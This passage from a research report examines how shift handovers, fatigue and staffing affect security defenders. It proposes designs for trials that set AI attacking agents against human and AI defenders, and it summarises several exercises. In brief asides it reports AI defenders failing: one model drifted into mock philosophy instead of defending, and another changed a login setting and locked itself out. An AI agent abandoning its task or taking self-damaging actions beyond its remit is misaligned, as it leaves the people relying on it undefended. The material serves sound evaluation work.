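Researchers have studied handovers for longer in other dangerous jobs. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, re-examined notes from about 420 hours of observation in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 handover strategies and found 19 of them in at least one setting. Staff almost always handed over face to face, usually in 15 minutes or less, and those in the middle of a short critical task finished it first.

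Mission control had the most thorough practice. Outgoing controllers wrote a summary beforehand, worked alongside their replacements for an hour and explained the team's position on plans that might change. In one case, the outgoing controller explained that the team thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during re-entry, so that the incoming controller could defend that view if the question came up again. In the invented SOC case, the outgoing analyst would say something like "I think this was the update, but if the account turns up anywhere else, isolate the server".

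The notes also give a rare count of how often a newcomer challenges what the outgoing person believes. In 16 handovers at mission control, eight of the 75 questions were attempts to find errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?", an average of one for every two handovers. The other questions helped get the information across by asking for details, confirming that the newcomer had understood, or starting an update or a new topic.

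Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of the strategies worked, and a practice may be common in dangerous workplaces without being effective. They did not see incoming staff read information back to confirm it in any of the four settings, although reading back is part of the hospital programme with the best evidence behind it.

That programme is I-PASS, named after the five parts of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports its introduction to junior doctors on children's wards in nine North American hospitals. At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors for another six months, at the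 same time of year as the first count. The table gives errors per 100 admissions, based on 10,740 admissions in total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (not reliable) |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 (not reliable) |

Errors fell by 23% overall, while handover time rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third. This result is the most relevant to defenders, because a diagnosis, like a suspicion about an account, often builds up from incomplete evidence over several shifts. The last row serves as a check, since a better handover should not affect unpreventable harm, and it hardly changed.

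The study had no control group, though. It compared each hospital only with itself, so anything else that improved during the year between the two counts could have contributed to the result. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were reviewing. Two doctors who did not know the period then classified each incident, but they agreed only 70% of the time before discussing their differences. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero. That drop is hard to attribute to handovers alone, and staff may have begun to record such errors differently.

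The hospitals also varied a great deal. Two of the nine had by far the most errors at the start, and they account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Across the other seven, the error rate fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions. Errors did not reliably fall at three hospitals, although written and spoken handovers improved at all nine. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar mixed result from a smaller study. Eight of nine elements of the handover were better 18 months later, but readmissions did not reliably change.

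Kent and colleagues repeat a much larger figure, that miscommunication during handovers accounts for 80% of major errors in healthcare. The I-PASS results make this doubtful, at least for errors in general, because about half of the errors at the start of the study involved medication, and these barely declined when handovers got much better.

### When a handover replaces nobody

A German trial compared handing over with not handing over at all, whereas Starmer's team had compared good handovers with ordinary ones. In *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*, Meersch and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,817 patients having major surgery either to keep one anaesthetist throughout or to have a second one take over partway. They noted that a handover could help by reducing fatigue or do harm by losing information, and both possibilities also apply to defenders. Within 30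 days, 30% of the patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 33% of the others. The true difference could plausibly range from 7 percentage points in favour of handovers to 2 against.

None of the hospitals used a standard handover procedure, so informal handovers did no detectable harm in this trial. Relief probably brought little benefit either, because the first handover typically came after less than two and a half hours, when the first anaesthetist was unlikely to be very tired. An anaesthetist who takes over can also see the patient's condition on the monitors, whereas the next analyst can learn of the day analyst's doubt about a login only from her or her notes.

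In hospital records, by contrast, handovers are associated with worse outcomes. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined this trial with 13 studies of past operations, covering over a million patients in total. Operations with a handover had a 44% higher risk of death or complications, though results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

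The most likely reason for the disagreement is that operations that go badly take longer, and longer operations are more likely to span a shift change. Most of the studies adjusted for the length and severity of surgery, but records rarely capture everything that made a case difficult. A SOC would have the same problem if it compared incidents handled by one shift with incidents handled by several. One of Kent's responders said their team rarely hands over anything except severe incidents, so the incidents handled by several shifts would look worse even if every handover were perfect.

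One study in Zou's review covered 140,754 operations at an American hospital and separated permanent handovers from short breaks after which the original anaesthetist returned. Permanent handovers made no reliable difference to outcomes, while breaks were associated with 7% lower odds of a bad outcome. This fits the idea that rest helps and losing the original person's knowledge hurts, but people may also be more willing to take a break when an operation is going well. A SOC analyst who returns from a break still remembers what she suspected, so breaks within a shift may offer some of the benefit of relief without the loss of knowledge in a handover.

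### Fewer people on duty

Twelve-hour shifts need two handovers a day, compared with three for eight-hour shifts, but they leave people less time to sleep. Staffing may matter as much as shift length or the number of handovers. One of Kent's responders had moved staff from nights and weekends to afternoons, when his centre was busiest.

Such a rota can produce large differences in staffing between hours. If the manager of a ten-person team keeps one person on duty at every hour, instead of about two, and schedules everyone else for weekday office hours, nearly seven people will be working on a Tuesday afternoon and one on a Saturday night. The person working alone has nobody to ask for a second opinion and nobody to cover breaks.

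The analyst on duty may also have to wake someone up before the response can begin. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 48% of respondents said their internal responders handle incidents as an ad hoc duty. A delay between detection and response could let an attack run reach its goal even if the analyst spotted it immediately.

Night work in hospitals has the same features. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes night doctors who have more patients than the day staff, don't know most of them, and get less senior supervision. A well-rested doctor would still have these disadvantages, and so would a night analyst.

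A large trial in children's intensive care units shows that staffing can outweigh fatigue. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues compared a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more with one that limited junior doctors' shifts to 16 hours. Each unit used both schedules, in random order. The doctors made 53% more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts, according to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French advice on staffing intensive care.

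Removing the long shifts had left each doctor with more patients. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the difference between the schedules disappeared. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts* also reports that the units with the heaviest workloads beforehand did worst under the new schedule. Before the change, each junior doctor had ten patients at one site and four or five at another. In an earlier single-hospital study that kept the workload constant, doctors made 36% fewer errors without 24-hour shifts.

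Together, the two studies suggest that shorter shifts help when each person has the same amount to do and can backfire otherwise. This is less certain than the trial's main result, because the researchers randomised the schedules but not the number of patients. Shorter shifts also tend to mean more handovers, which may have caused some of the extra errors.

Shortening shifts also leaves a blue team with fewer people on duty at once. Twelve people can cover a whole day in two 12-hour shifts of six or three eight-hour shifts of four. On the shorter shifts, each defender would have 50% more alerts to deal with. An organiser who shortened the shifts to reduce fatigue, and then saw detection fall, might wrongly conclude that fatigue had never mattered.

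### What out-of-hours incident counts can show

Companies that investigate break-ins often publish the share of attacks that took place at night, at weekends or on holidays, particularly for ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. A high share does not by itself show that tired night staff miss attacks, because most of the week falls outside office hours. Office hours of 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, cover only 40 of the week's 168 hours. If attacks were spread evenly through the week, 76% would happen outside those hours, including 29% at the weekend.

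Even a share well above 76% has at least three possible explanations. Attackers may prefer those hours, fewer defenders may be on duty, or the defenders on duty may be tired. The number of damaging incidents depends on two quantities:

damaging incidents = attempts × share of attempts that nobody stops in time

The number of attempts changes under the first explanation, and the share of attempts that nobody stops changes under the other two. In the invented figures below, all three explanations produce the same record of damage, with 89% of it outside working hours.

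| Explanation | Attempts in office hours | Attempts at other times | Not stopped in office hours | Not stopped at other times | Damaging incidents (office hours / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers prefer other times | 100 | 800 | 20% | 20% | 20 / 160 |
| Fewer defenders on duty | 100 | 320 | 20% | 50% | 20 / 160 |
| Tired defenders on duty | 100 | 320 | 20% | 50% | 20 / 160 |

A count of damaging incidents fills in only the last column. Incident response companies seldom hear about the attempts that a customer's own staff stopped, so they can't fill in the other columns. Even if they could, the complete data would only rule the first explanation in or out. It would not distinguish thin staffing from tiredness, because their rows are identical. Researchers would also need to know how many people were on duty, how long they had been awake and how many alerts each of them had.

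The recorded time of an attack can also mislead. An intruder may get in on a Tuesday afternoon, move around the network for several days and encrypt the files on Saturday night. A report that dates attacks by encryption will list this as a weekend attack, although the alerts that could have stopped it arrived while the office was fully staffed. Dating attacks by discovery causes the opposite problem, because staff find weekend attacks when they come in on Monday morning. The service account incident would probably be recorded at 02:10, but the best chance to catch the intruder was at 18:40, and what followed depended on a handover.

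Most published counts come from companies that sell round-the-clock monitoring, emergency response or backups, and frightening figures for nights and weekends help sell all three. The counts may still be accurate, but this commercial interest may influence which hours a company counts as "out of hours" and whether it mentions the 76%. Official figures would be free of this interest but would still consist largely of successful attacks, since an organisation has little reason to report an attack it stopped.

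Some comparisons could better separate the effects of thin staffing from those of fatigue. On a Saturday afternoon, staffing is often thin but the analysts are awake at a normal hour, so a high miss rate then would point to staffing more than to the body clock. In follow-the-sun centres, analysts work during their own daytime even when it is 03:00 at the organisation under attack. If they missed as many attacks as a local night shift of the same size, with the same alerts and knowledge of the network, fatigue would be an unlikely explanation for the night shift's misses. This comparison would need records of the attacks that defenders stopped as well as those they missed. The follow-the-sun teams would also have to hand over well, because misses caused by lost information could offset any benefit of working in the daytime.

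## Trials of AI attackers against defended networks

In 2026, organisers set AI attackers against defended networks in exercises lasting from one working day to a week, and in experiments of up to 12 hours. These events are long enough for human defenders to tire, whereas most laboratory experiments on cyber tasks stop after an hour. Published accounts usually give the length of the event and the winner, but rarely what time each attack began or how long the person on duty had been working.

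### Eight hours at Standoff

Standoff is a series of exercises run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) describes an eight-hour event in October. SOC teams from government, banking, retail, telecoms and other sectors investigated attacks by people and by AI agents, which are programs that choose their own tools and plan their next steps. An automated investigation system from Positive Technologies ran alongside the teams.

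The teams had to reconstruct each attack from its entry point to the attacker's goal. The organisers scored them on accuracy and on the possible damage to the business. Complete evidence counted for more if personal data had leaked, and speed counted for more if equipment had stopped working. The winning team, NullSec, preserved the most profit for its virtual company, and beCloud won an award for identifying the source of attacks most accurately.

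None of these measures shows what share of attack runs the defenders caught. A team might score well by reconstructing an attack after the attacker had finished, but that would not count as catching it. Antipov does not report a detection rate, start times, shift pattern or handovers. If most of the AI attacks came in the last two hours, for example, a comparison with the human attacks would partly reflect the defenders' tiredness.

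AI attackers' failures can also make it harder to measure defenders' fatigue. If an agent gets stuck in the second hour, its attack can't be used to measure how alert the defenders are in the eighth. In a separate test in September, only 33 of 310 AI agents completed a full training attack.

Standoff 365 (2026) lists the same hours for attackers and defenders at a larger Standoff event in June, 10:00 to 20:00 for three days, with a final attack period from 10:00 to 13:00 on the fourth. The attacks total 33 hours, none of them at night. Defenders who went home to sleep could tire during a ten-hour day, but the event could not show how they would have performed at 04:00.

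Antipov reports that 23 attacking teams caused 245 critical events in June and that defenders identified 551 incidents. Dividing one number by the other would not give a detection rate, because one critical event may involve several incidents and the number of attempts is missing.

*Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Positive Technologies has also announced a range where SOC teams will train against a group of AI agents that choose their own attack route. If teams can use the range at different hours, it could provide the repeated runs that a one-day event cannot.

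### NATO and college exercises

Crossed Swords is an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that the active phase in 2026 lasted from 2 to 6 November and involved more than 250 people from over 40 countries. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the organisers added AI agents to the training in offensive operations. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) says that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month, presumably Crossed Swords.

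*Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) describes the exercise's purpose as improving the skills of command staff and technical specialists, so its organisers can succeed without calculating a detection rate. The dates also do not show how many shifts the defenders worked. Five days could mean 15 eight-hour shifts with round-the-clock cover, or five working days if everyone left in the evening.

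Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes two rounds of American collegiate competitions in which the company's model, Claude, defended a network against the organisers' human red team. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier, though the red team attacked it less aggressively than it attacked the student teams. Claude came 6th of 9 in a 16-hour regional round held over two days.

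Anthropic reports the teams' rankings but not the share of attacks each team caught. It does not compare the first day with the second or mention whether students took turns. A team whose members had all worked for 16 hours would be more tired than one that rotated.

### Five people and a scripted opponent

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. Five people with experience in log analysis each defended a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours, roughly the time the attacker needed when unopposed. The attacker was an automated tool, not a language model. It ran in either an exploratory setting, roaming the network, or a guided one, taking the fastest route to one machine.

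The researchers added up the damage from the attack and the disruption from the defenders' own countermeasures, such as switching machines off, but did not score detection.

| Attacker's setting | Total cost with no defence | Total cost with a human defender | Damage by the attacker | Disruption by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 10,875 | 2,875 | 1,806 | 1,069 |
| Guided | 2,883 | 2,956 | 2,141 | 815 |

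Human defenders reduced the damage by 83% against the exploratory attacker but by only 26% against the guided one, where their countermeasures cost slightly more than they saved. These figures are rough because only two people faced the first attacker and three faced the second. They are also averages over whole sessions, so they don't show whether anyone got worse in the second hour.

The researchers also ran 134 sessions with software defending the network or with no active defence. Before each one, they restored the network to the same saved state, which an experimenter cannot do with a person. The software defenders always chose the same action when given the same information, so they could not tire.

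The hour of an attack might also matter because office activity varies through the day. In the sessions, the rate of false alerts roughly doubled when simulated staff were sending emails and opening files, from 1.7% to 3.3% per possible attack step in each 30-second interval. The software defenders also did worse on average with staff present. A real office has less of this activity at 03:00, which could make an intruder easier to spot and partly offset the night shift's sleepiness.

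### AI systems on both sides

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two large practice networks defended by AI. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company that employs most of the researchers. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

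| Network | Defender | Session length | First detection | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | – | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 h | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | About 20 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | – | 16, some outside the original 15 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 32 min | 0 of 15 |
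| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | Never | 0 of 15 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the Claude defender tripled the time the attacker needed on the company network, from about 4 hours to 12. But they also say the attacker took the decisive step, gaining control of the company's user accounts, about four and a half hours into the defended session, which continued long after that. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on which event counts as the goal, and each figure comes from a single session.

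Detecting an attack was also different from defeating it. On the company network, the Claude defender noticed the attacker at about two hours, before the decisive step, so by the usual definition it caught the run, but it still lost. On the military network, alias2-mini never noticed the attacker, who failed because the network was already well protected. Judging the defenders only by whether the attacker reached its goal would be misleading in both cases.

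Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, repeated the contest 20 times on the same two networks, with the attacker imitating five known hacking groups. Each session lasted about six hours, including the defender's half-hour head start. The researchers scored all ten sessions on the company network as attacker wins. On the military network, they scored nine of the ten as successful defences and one as a draw.

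Thirteen sessions have a detection time, ranging from 8 minutes to about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. The defender never noticed the attacker in three sessions according to the text, or in four according to the detailed results. Fast detection did not help much. In the session with the 8-minute detection, the attacker still went on to compromise all 12 machines.

In one session on the military network, the attacker broke into two machines after the defender's session had ended, a situation similar to an unstaffed hour at a SOC. The researchers still counted this as a marginal success for the defence, although they counted a session with two compromised machines on the company network as a win for the attacker. They also argue that longer sessions would not have changed any result, which is hard to reconcile with the break-ins that occurred after the defender had stopped.

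### How AI defenders decline

A long session can impair AI defenders, even though they don't get sleepy. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, records of earlier work fill this window, and the surrounding software then replaces older material with a summary that loses details.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that in sessions of more than eight hours, the attacking agent lost information in this way and repeated work. Saving important findings to files reduced the problem but did not remove it. The same could happen to a defender. Anthropic had Claude summarize its progress during the college competitions, and this generally worked. But in one qualifier, Claude eventually wrote pages of mock philosophy about the nature of security instead of defending the network.

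These summaries resemble shift handovers, since the model continues with only the information they contain. Anthropic describes a server that displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters whenever someone logged on. The animation filled the context window, and after the summary Claude no longer had the information that it was trying to log on.

An AI defender hands over after it has read a certain amount of text, rather than at a fixed hour as human teams usually do. An hour with many alerts could therefore impair it more than a quiet night. The amount of text processed may be a better measure of its time on task than hours worked.

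AI defenders can also fail suddenly. In the fourth hour of its session on the company network, alias2-mini changed a login setting on its own machine and permanently locked itself out. Its detection by hour would show a sudden drop to zero, whereas a tired person at that point usually still catches something. Averaging this session with others could make the drop look like gradual fatigue.

### Attacks that last minutes or days

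The longer an attack run lasts, the more the defenders' condition can change during it. If a run starts at a random moment, the average number of shift handovers during it is its length divided by the length of a shift. The table applies this calculation to several durations from the trials, as if people working in shifts had defended the networks.

| Length of run | Handovers with 8-hour shifts | Handovers with 12-hour shifts |
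|---|---|---|
| 84 minutes | 18% chance of one | 12% chance of one |
| 4 h 11 min | 52% chance of one | 35% chance of one |
| 12 h 9 min | One or two | Almost always one |
| 48 h | Six | Four |

In the 84-minute run from *Synthetic APTs*, one attacker took over the company network without the defender noticing. A run this short would usually fall within a single shift, with the same people at about the same level of tiredness throughout. If an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert, as the SherAgent study found, one person could complete only four to eight investigations in that time. The attacker might therefore win even against a well-rested analyst, because the crucial alert was ninth in the queue.

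A longer run averages over good and bad hours. Suppose that a 12-hour day shift detects a hidden attacker at a rate of 0.06 per hour and the night shift at half that rate. The chance of catching a run is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the sum of the hourly rates over the run. A one-hour run has a 6% chance of detection by day and 3% by night. For a run that fills a whole shift, the chances are 51% and 30%. A 24-hour run meets both shifts in full, so its chance is 66% whenever it starts. (This assumes that the attacker is equally visible throughout. If most of the visible activity falls in one part of the run, the starting hour still matters.)

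AI attackers may be moving towards the short end of this range. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI agents solved each of a set of hacking challenges in under an hour. People using 2025 chatbots had been given eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. In a contest that Anthropic describes, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. Neither event had defenders, who may slow an attacker down, but stronger models have since appeared.

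The low cost of AI attackers also makes very long runs practical. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human attackers on a live university network by the weaknesses they found. Some versions of their AI system cost $18 an hour, while a professional cost $60. At those rates, 24 hours of continuous work costs $432 for the AI and $1,440 for people, who would also have to work in shifts.

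An AI attacker's pace can depend on a person. During long sessions in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent sometimes stopped and waited until an operator told it to continue. If the operator had been asleep, the run would have lasted longer and spanned more of the defenders' shifts. A trial report that gives only start and end times would omit these pauses.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend evaluations with active defenders, and acknowledge that the results will then depend on the defenders' skill.

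### Defenders who expect an attack

Defenders at Standoff know that attacks are coming. In June, they identified about 17 incidents an hour in total. A team that saw nothing suspicious for an hour would have good reason to look harder, while an analyst at an ordinary SOC would probably conclude that the hour was quiet.

Signal detection theory shows how much this expectation could matter. For an observer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the best criterion is

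c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of events that the observer believes to be attacks. Take a defender with a sensitivity of 2.5. If one event in three is an attack, the best criterion catches about 83% of attacks. If the share is one in ten, it catches 64%, and if it is one in a hundred, 28%. Sensitivity is the same in all three cases.

Real analysts usually consider a missed intrusion much worse than a needless escalation, so their detection rate should fall less steeply than this. It probably still falls, because people miss more signals when signals are rare. The detection rate in an announced exercise may therefore be higher than the same people would achieve in an ordinary week.

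A visiting blue team detects less because it doesn't know the network. In an announced trial on a SOC's own network, the defenders know the network and expect an attack, so the trial could overstate everyday detection the most.

Knowing the schedule may also change how detection varies over time. Defenders who know that attacks stop at 20:00 can save effort for the last hour, or relax as soon as they think the attackers have given up. The AI defenders in both sets of trials had a similar advantage because they had half an hour to prepare before the attacks began. At a working SOC, an attack may already be under way when the shift begins.

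## Designing a trial when defenders change over time

Two AI attackers that are equally hard to detect can get different scores if one attacks mostly in the morning and the other mostly in the late afternoon. Organisers can prevent this when they plan a trial, and can sometimes correct for it afterwards. The worked examples below use invented numbers except where a source is named, because estimates of the size of the decline from experiments and work records vary too widely.

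### Equal models with unequal scores

Suppose defenders catch 80% of runs that begin early in a shift and 65% of runs that begin late, whichever model is attacking. Model A starts early in 75% of its runs and model B in 25%. Their expected rates are

Model A: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 65% = 76.25%

Model B: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 65% = 68.75%

Model B looks 7.5 points stealthier, although the two models are equally able. The false gap equals the difference in their shares of early starts (50 points) multiplied by the defenders' decline (15 points), so it is zero if either is zero.

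This can easily happen by accident, for example if model B takes longer to set up each day or the organisers finish all of A's runs before starting B's. Adding runs doesn't correct the error and only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With about 550 runs per model, a gap of 7.5 points would usually be statistically significant.

If the organisers logged the start times, they can compare the models separately within early and late runs. Giving the two halves equal weight then puts both models at 72.5%. This correction does not work if A attacked only early and B only late, because the models then have no runs at the same hour to compare.

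### A detection rate that falls during the shift

Splitting a shift into early and late is crude. A finer model lets the detection hazard, the rate at which defenders detect the remaining runs, fall steadily:

h(t) = h₀e^(−βt)

Here t is the number of hours since the shift began, h₀ is the hazard at the start and β sets how fast it falls. If h₀ is 0.5 per hour and β is 0.05, the hazard drops by about 5% an hour and is a third lower after eight hours. The chance of catching a run that starts s hours into the shift and lasts L hours is

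P = 1 − exp{−(h₀/β)[e^(−βs) − e^(−β(s+L))]}

| Length of run | Caught if it starts with the shift | Caught if it starts at hour six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | 17% | 5 points |
| 2 hours | 61% | 51% | 11 points |
| 6 hours | 93% | 85% | 7 points |

The starting hour matters most for runs of middling length. Very short runs usually escape at any hour, and very long ones rarely do.

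A faster attacker also gives defenders less time to detect it. A model that leaves just as many traces per hour but needs only one hour would be caught 39% of the time at the start of a shift, instead of 61%. The share caught therefore depends on both stealth and speed. It is still the figure that matters to the network's owner, but the hazard shows how much of a model's advantage comes from being hard to detect.

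The smooth curve is a simplification, since detection probably recovers after each break. With enough runs, an analyst can instead estimate a separate hazard for each hour.

### Handovers, practice and differences between teams

Other influences can enter the model as multipliers of the hazard, each equal to 1 when it has no effect.

A handover resets t to zero but may lower the hazard for a while if information is lost. Take a two-hour run that begins in the last hour of an eight-hour shift. If the same people stayed on, they would catch it 49% of the time. A fresh shift that knew everything the old one knew would raise this to 56%. If lost information halved the new shift's hazard for its first hour, the figure would be 44%. Whether relief helps depends on the quality of the handover, so an analyst should estimate the effect rather than assume a benefit.

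Practice raises the hazard. A team doing back-to-back two-hour runs has completed three by hour six. If each run raised the hazard by 10%, the combined gain of 33% would nearly cancel the 26% lost to time on task.

Differences between teams can make the hazard appear to fall even when nobody is tiring. If half the runs face a strong team with a constant hazard of 0.8 per hour and half face a weak team with 0.2, the average hazard starts at 0.5. After two hours, most of the runs still undetected are those facing the weak team, so the average among them is 0.34. Giving each team its own hazard multiplier largely removes this effect. It also helps to record hours since the run began separately from hours since the shift began.

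### Runs that end undetected

Some runs end without detection, and leaving them out makes defenders look far too good. Suppose that defenders detect six of ten runs after an average of one hour, and the other four continue undetected for two hours each. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of detections divided by all the hours in which a detection could have happened:

6 ÷ (6 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 0.43 per hour

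Counting only the detected runs would give 1.0 per hour. The other four runs are censored, which means we know only that the defenders would have taken more than two hours to notice them.

The same logic works when the hazard changes over time. If H is the hazard added up over the run, a detected run contributes h(t)e^(−H) to the likelihood, which is the hazard at the moment of detection times the probability of escaping detection until then. An undetected run contributes e^(−H). The analyst then finds the values of h₀ and β that make the observed results most probable.

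A report should count a run as an escape only if the attacker reached its goal undetected. If the agent crashed or the session ran out of time, neither side won, and the report should count the run separately. Treating such runs as escapes would overstate the attacker's success, and dropping them would discard hours in which the defenders detected nothing.

A fixed closing time can make defenders appear fatigued when they are not. If the event stops at 17:00, a run that starts at 16:00 gives defenders one hour instead of two. With a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour, they would catch 39% of these shortened runs and 63% of full-length ones. Either the last run must start early enough to finish, or the analysis must compare hazards instead of the percentage caught.

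The censoring calculation assumes that the timing of a run's end is unrelated to how soon detection would have occurred. An operator who stops a run because the defenders seem close to detection breaks this assumption, so stopping rules have to be fixed beforehand.

### Separating hours worked from the time of day

If every team starts at 09:00, a defender who has worked for six hours is always working at 15:00. An analyst could attribute a decline in performance to time on task, time of day, or any mixture of the two, and fit the data equally well. More runs with the same start time cannot separate the two effects, because time on task and time of day always change together.

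Staggered shifts break the link. The table shows how many hours each of three teams has worked at different times of day.

| Time of attack | Team starting at 08:00 | Team starting at 11:00 | Team starting at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1 | – | – |
| 12:00 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 15:00 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 18:00 | – | 7 | 4 |
| 21:00 | – | – | 7 |

If teams start at 09:00, 12:00 and 15:00, organisers can compare teams in their first, fourth and seventh hours of work just after 15:00. They can also compare how teams perform in their first hour at each of the three start times. Organisers should assign shifts at random, since people who volunteer for evenings may differ from people who avoid them.

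Hours awake complicate this. If everyone gets up at 07:00, all three teams have been awake for eight hours at 15:00, so a difference between them can't come from hours awake. But a difference between 09:00 and 15:00 could then come from the body clock or from the six extra hours awake. If each team instead gets up an hour before its shift, the comparison between teams at 15:00 becomes unclear, because the people who have worked longest have also been awake longest. Separating the effects of the body clock, hours awake and hours worked takes a mixture of waking times, which is hard to arrange outside a sleep laboratory. Most organisers will have to record waking times and accept that they can't fully separate two of the three effects.

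Defenders also gain practice as they work more hours, so the effects of practice and hours worked are hard to separate. Letting teams train on the network until they stop improving would weaken this link, as would randomly assigning teams to either an hour or a day of training.

The organisers can divide each shift into blocks of about two hours, give every model the same number of runs in each block, and choose each run's starting minute at random. The equal numbers remove the bias in the first example, and the random start times keep defenders from learning to expect attacks on the hour.

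### Which model goes first

When one team faces several models, the order can bias the comparison. Suppose that detection falls from 80% to 75%, 70% and 65% over four runs, and that two equally capable models take turns in the order ABAB. Defenders then catch A in an average of 75% of its runs and B in 70%. In the order ABBA, both average 72.5%. ABBA cancels the effect of the decline only if the decline is steady, so it is safer to give half the teams ABBA and the other half BAAB.

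Medical researchers call this design a cluster randomised crossover trial, in which whole groups, such as hospital wards, are assigned to different sequences of treatments. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) recommends such mirrored pairs of sequences to limit bias from changes between periods, including learning.

With four models, each team can face all of them once, in an order that also balances which model comes before which.

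| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Team 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Team 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Team 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced square, every model appears once in each position and follows every other model exactly once. The design comes from farming, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces it to a 1941 paper that used it to estimate both a treatment's own effect and its carryover, the effect it still has in the next period.

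Some carryover between attack runs is short-lived. A team may spend two hours cleaning up after a noisy attack, and during that time it may be unusually suspicious or too busy to look at anything else. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) shows that if carryover lasts two hours, the best design re-randomises the treatment every two hours, with the first and last blocks twice as long. A 12-hour shift would then have blocks of four, two, two and four hours. Switching faster would mix the effects of successive models, and switching more slowly would give fewer comparisons.

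After two hours, though, defenders still remember what they learned about an attacker. Once they learn that a model always creates a service account before it moves, they will look for that account in every later run. McKenzie and colleagues warn that crossover trials are unsuitable for treatments with lasting effects, and give training for clinicians as an example. An attack run also trains defenders. If A and B are versions of one company's model, they may attack in similar ways, and a team that has faced A will then be better prepared for B. In a trial with only two periods, researchers cannot tell this carryover from a real change in the gap between the models.

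The cleanest remedy is to use each team only once, but this requires a new team for every run. A less demanding option is to base the main comparison on each team's first run and treat later runs as supporting evidence. Changing the network and the goal between runs also helps, because defenders can then reuse what they learned about the attacker's general style but not its exact route.

One team can also pass what it learns to another. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, all of whom had run or were running trials of how AI access affects human performance. The interviewees suggested staggering schedules and recruiting from scattered places to keep participants from sharing what they knew. In a cyber trial, staggering can itself let information leak, because a team that finishes at 16:00 can warn one that started at 14:00.

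A stepped-wedge trial suits changes that cannot be reversed, such as a new tool that defenders would not willingly give up. All groups start without the change and adopt it at different, randomly chosen dates. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes one in which 11 contact centres followed five adoption sequences, and notes that time is a confounder by design, because groups with the change are observed later on average than groups without it. An exercise in which teams always face last year's model before this year's is also confounded by time, and cannot correct for it without staggered switching dates.

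### How many runs and teams

To tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 65%, with an 80% chance of finding the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual formula for the number of runs per group is

n = {1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]}² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. This gives 138 runs per group. Halving the gap to 7.5 points roughly quadruples the number.

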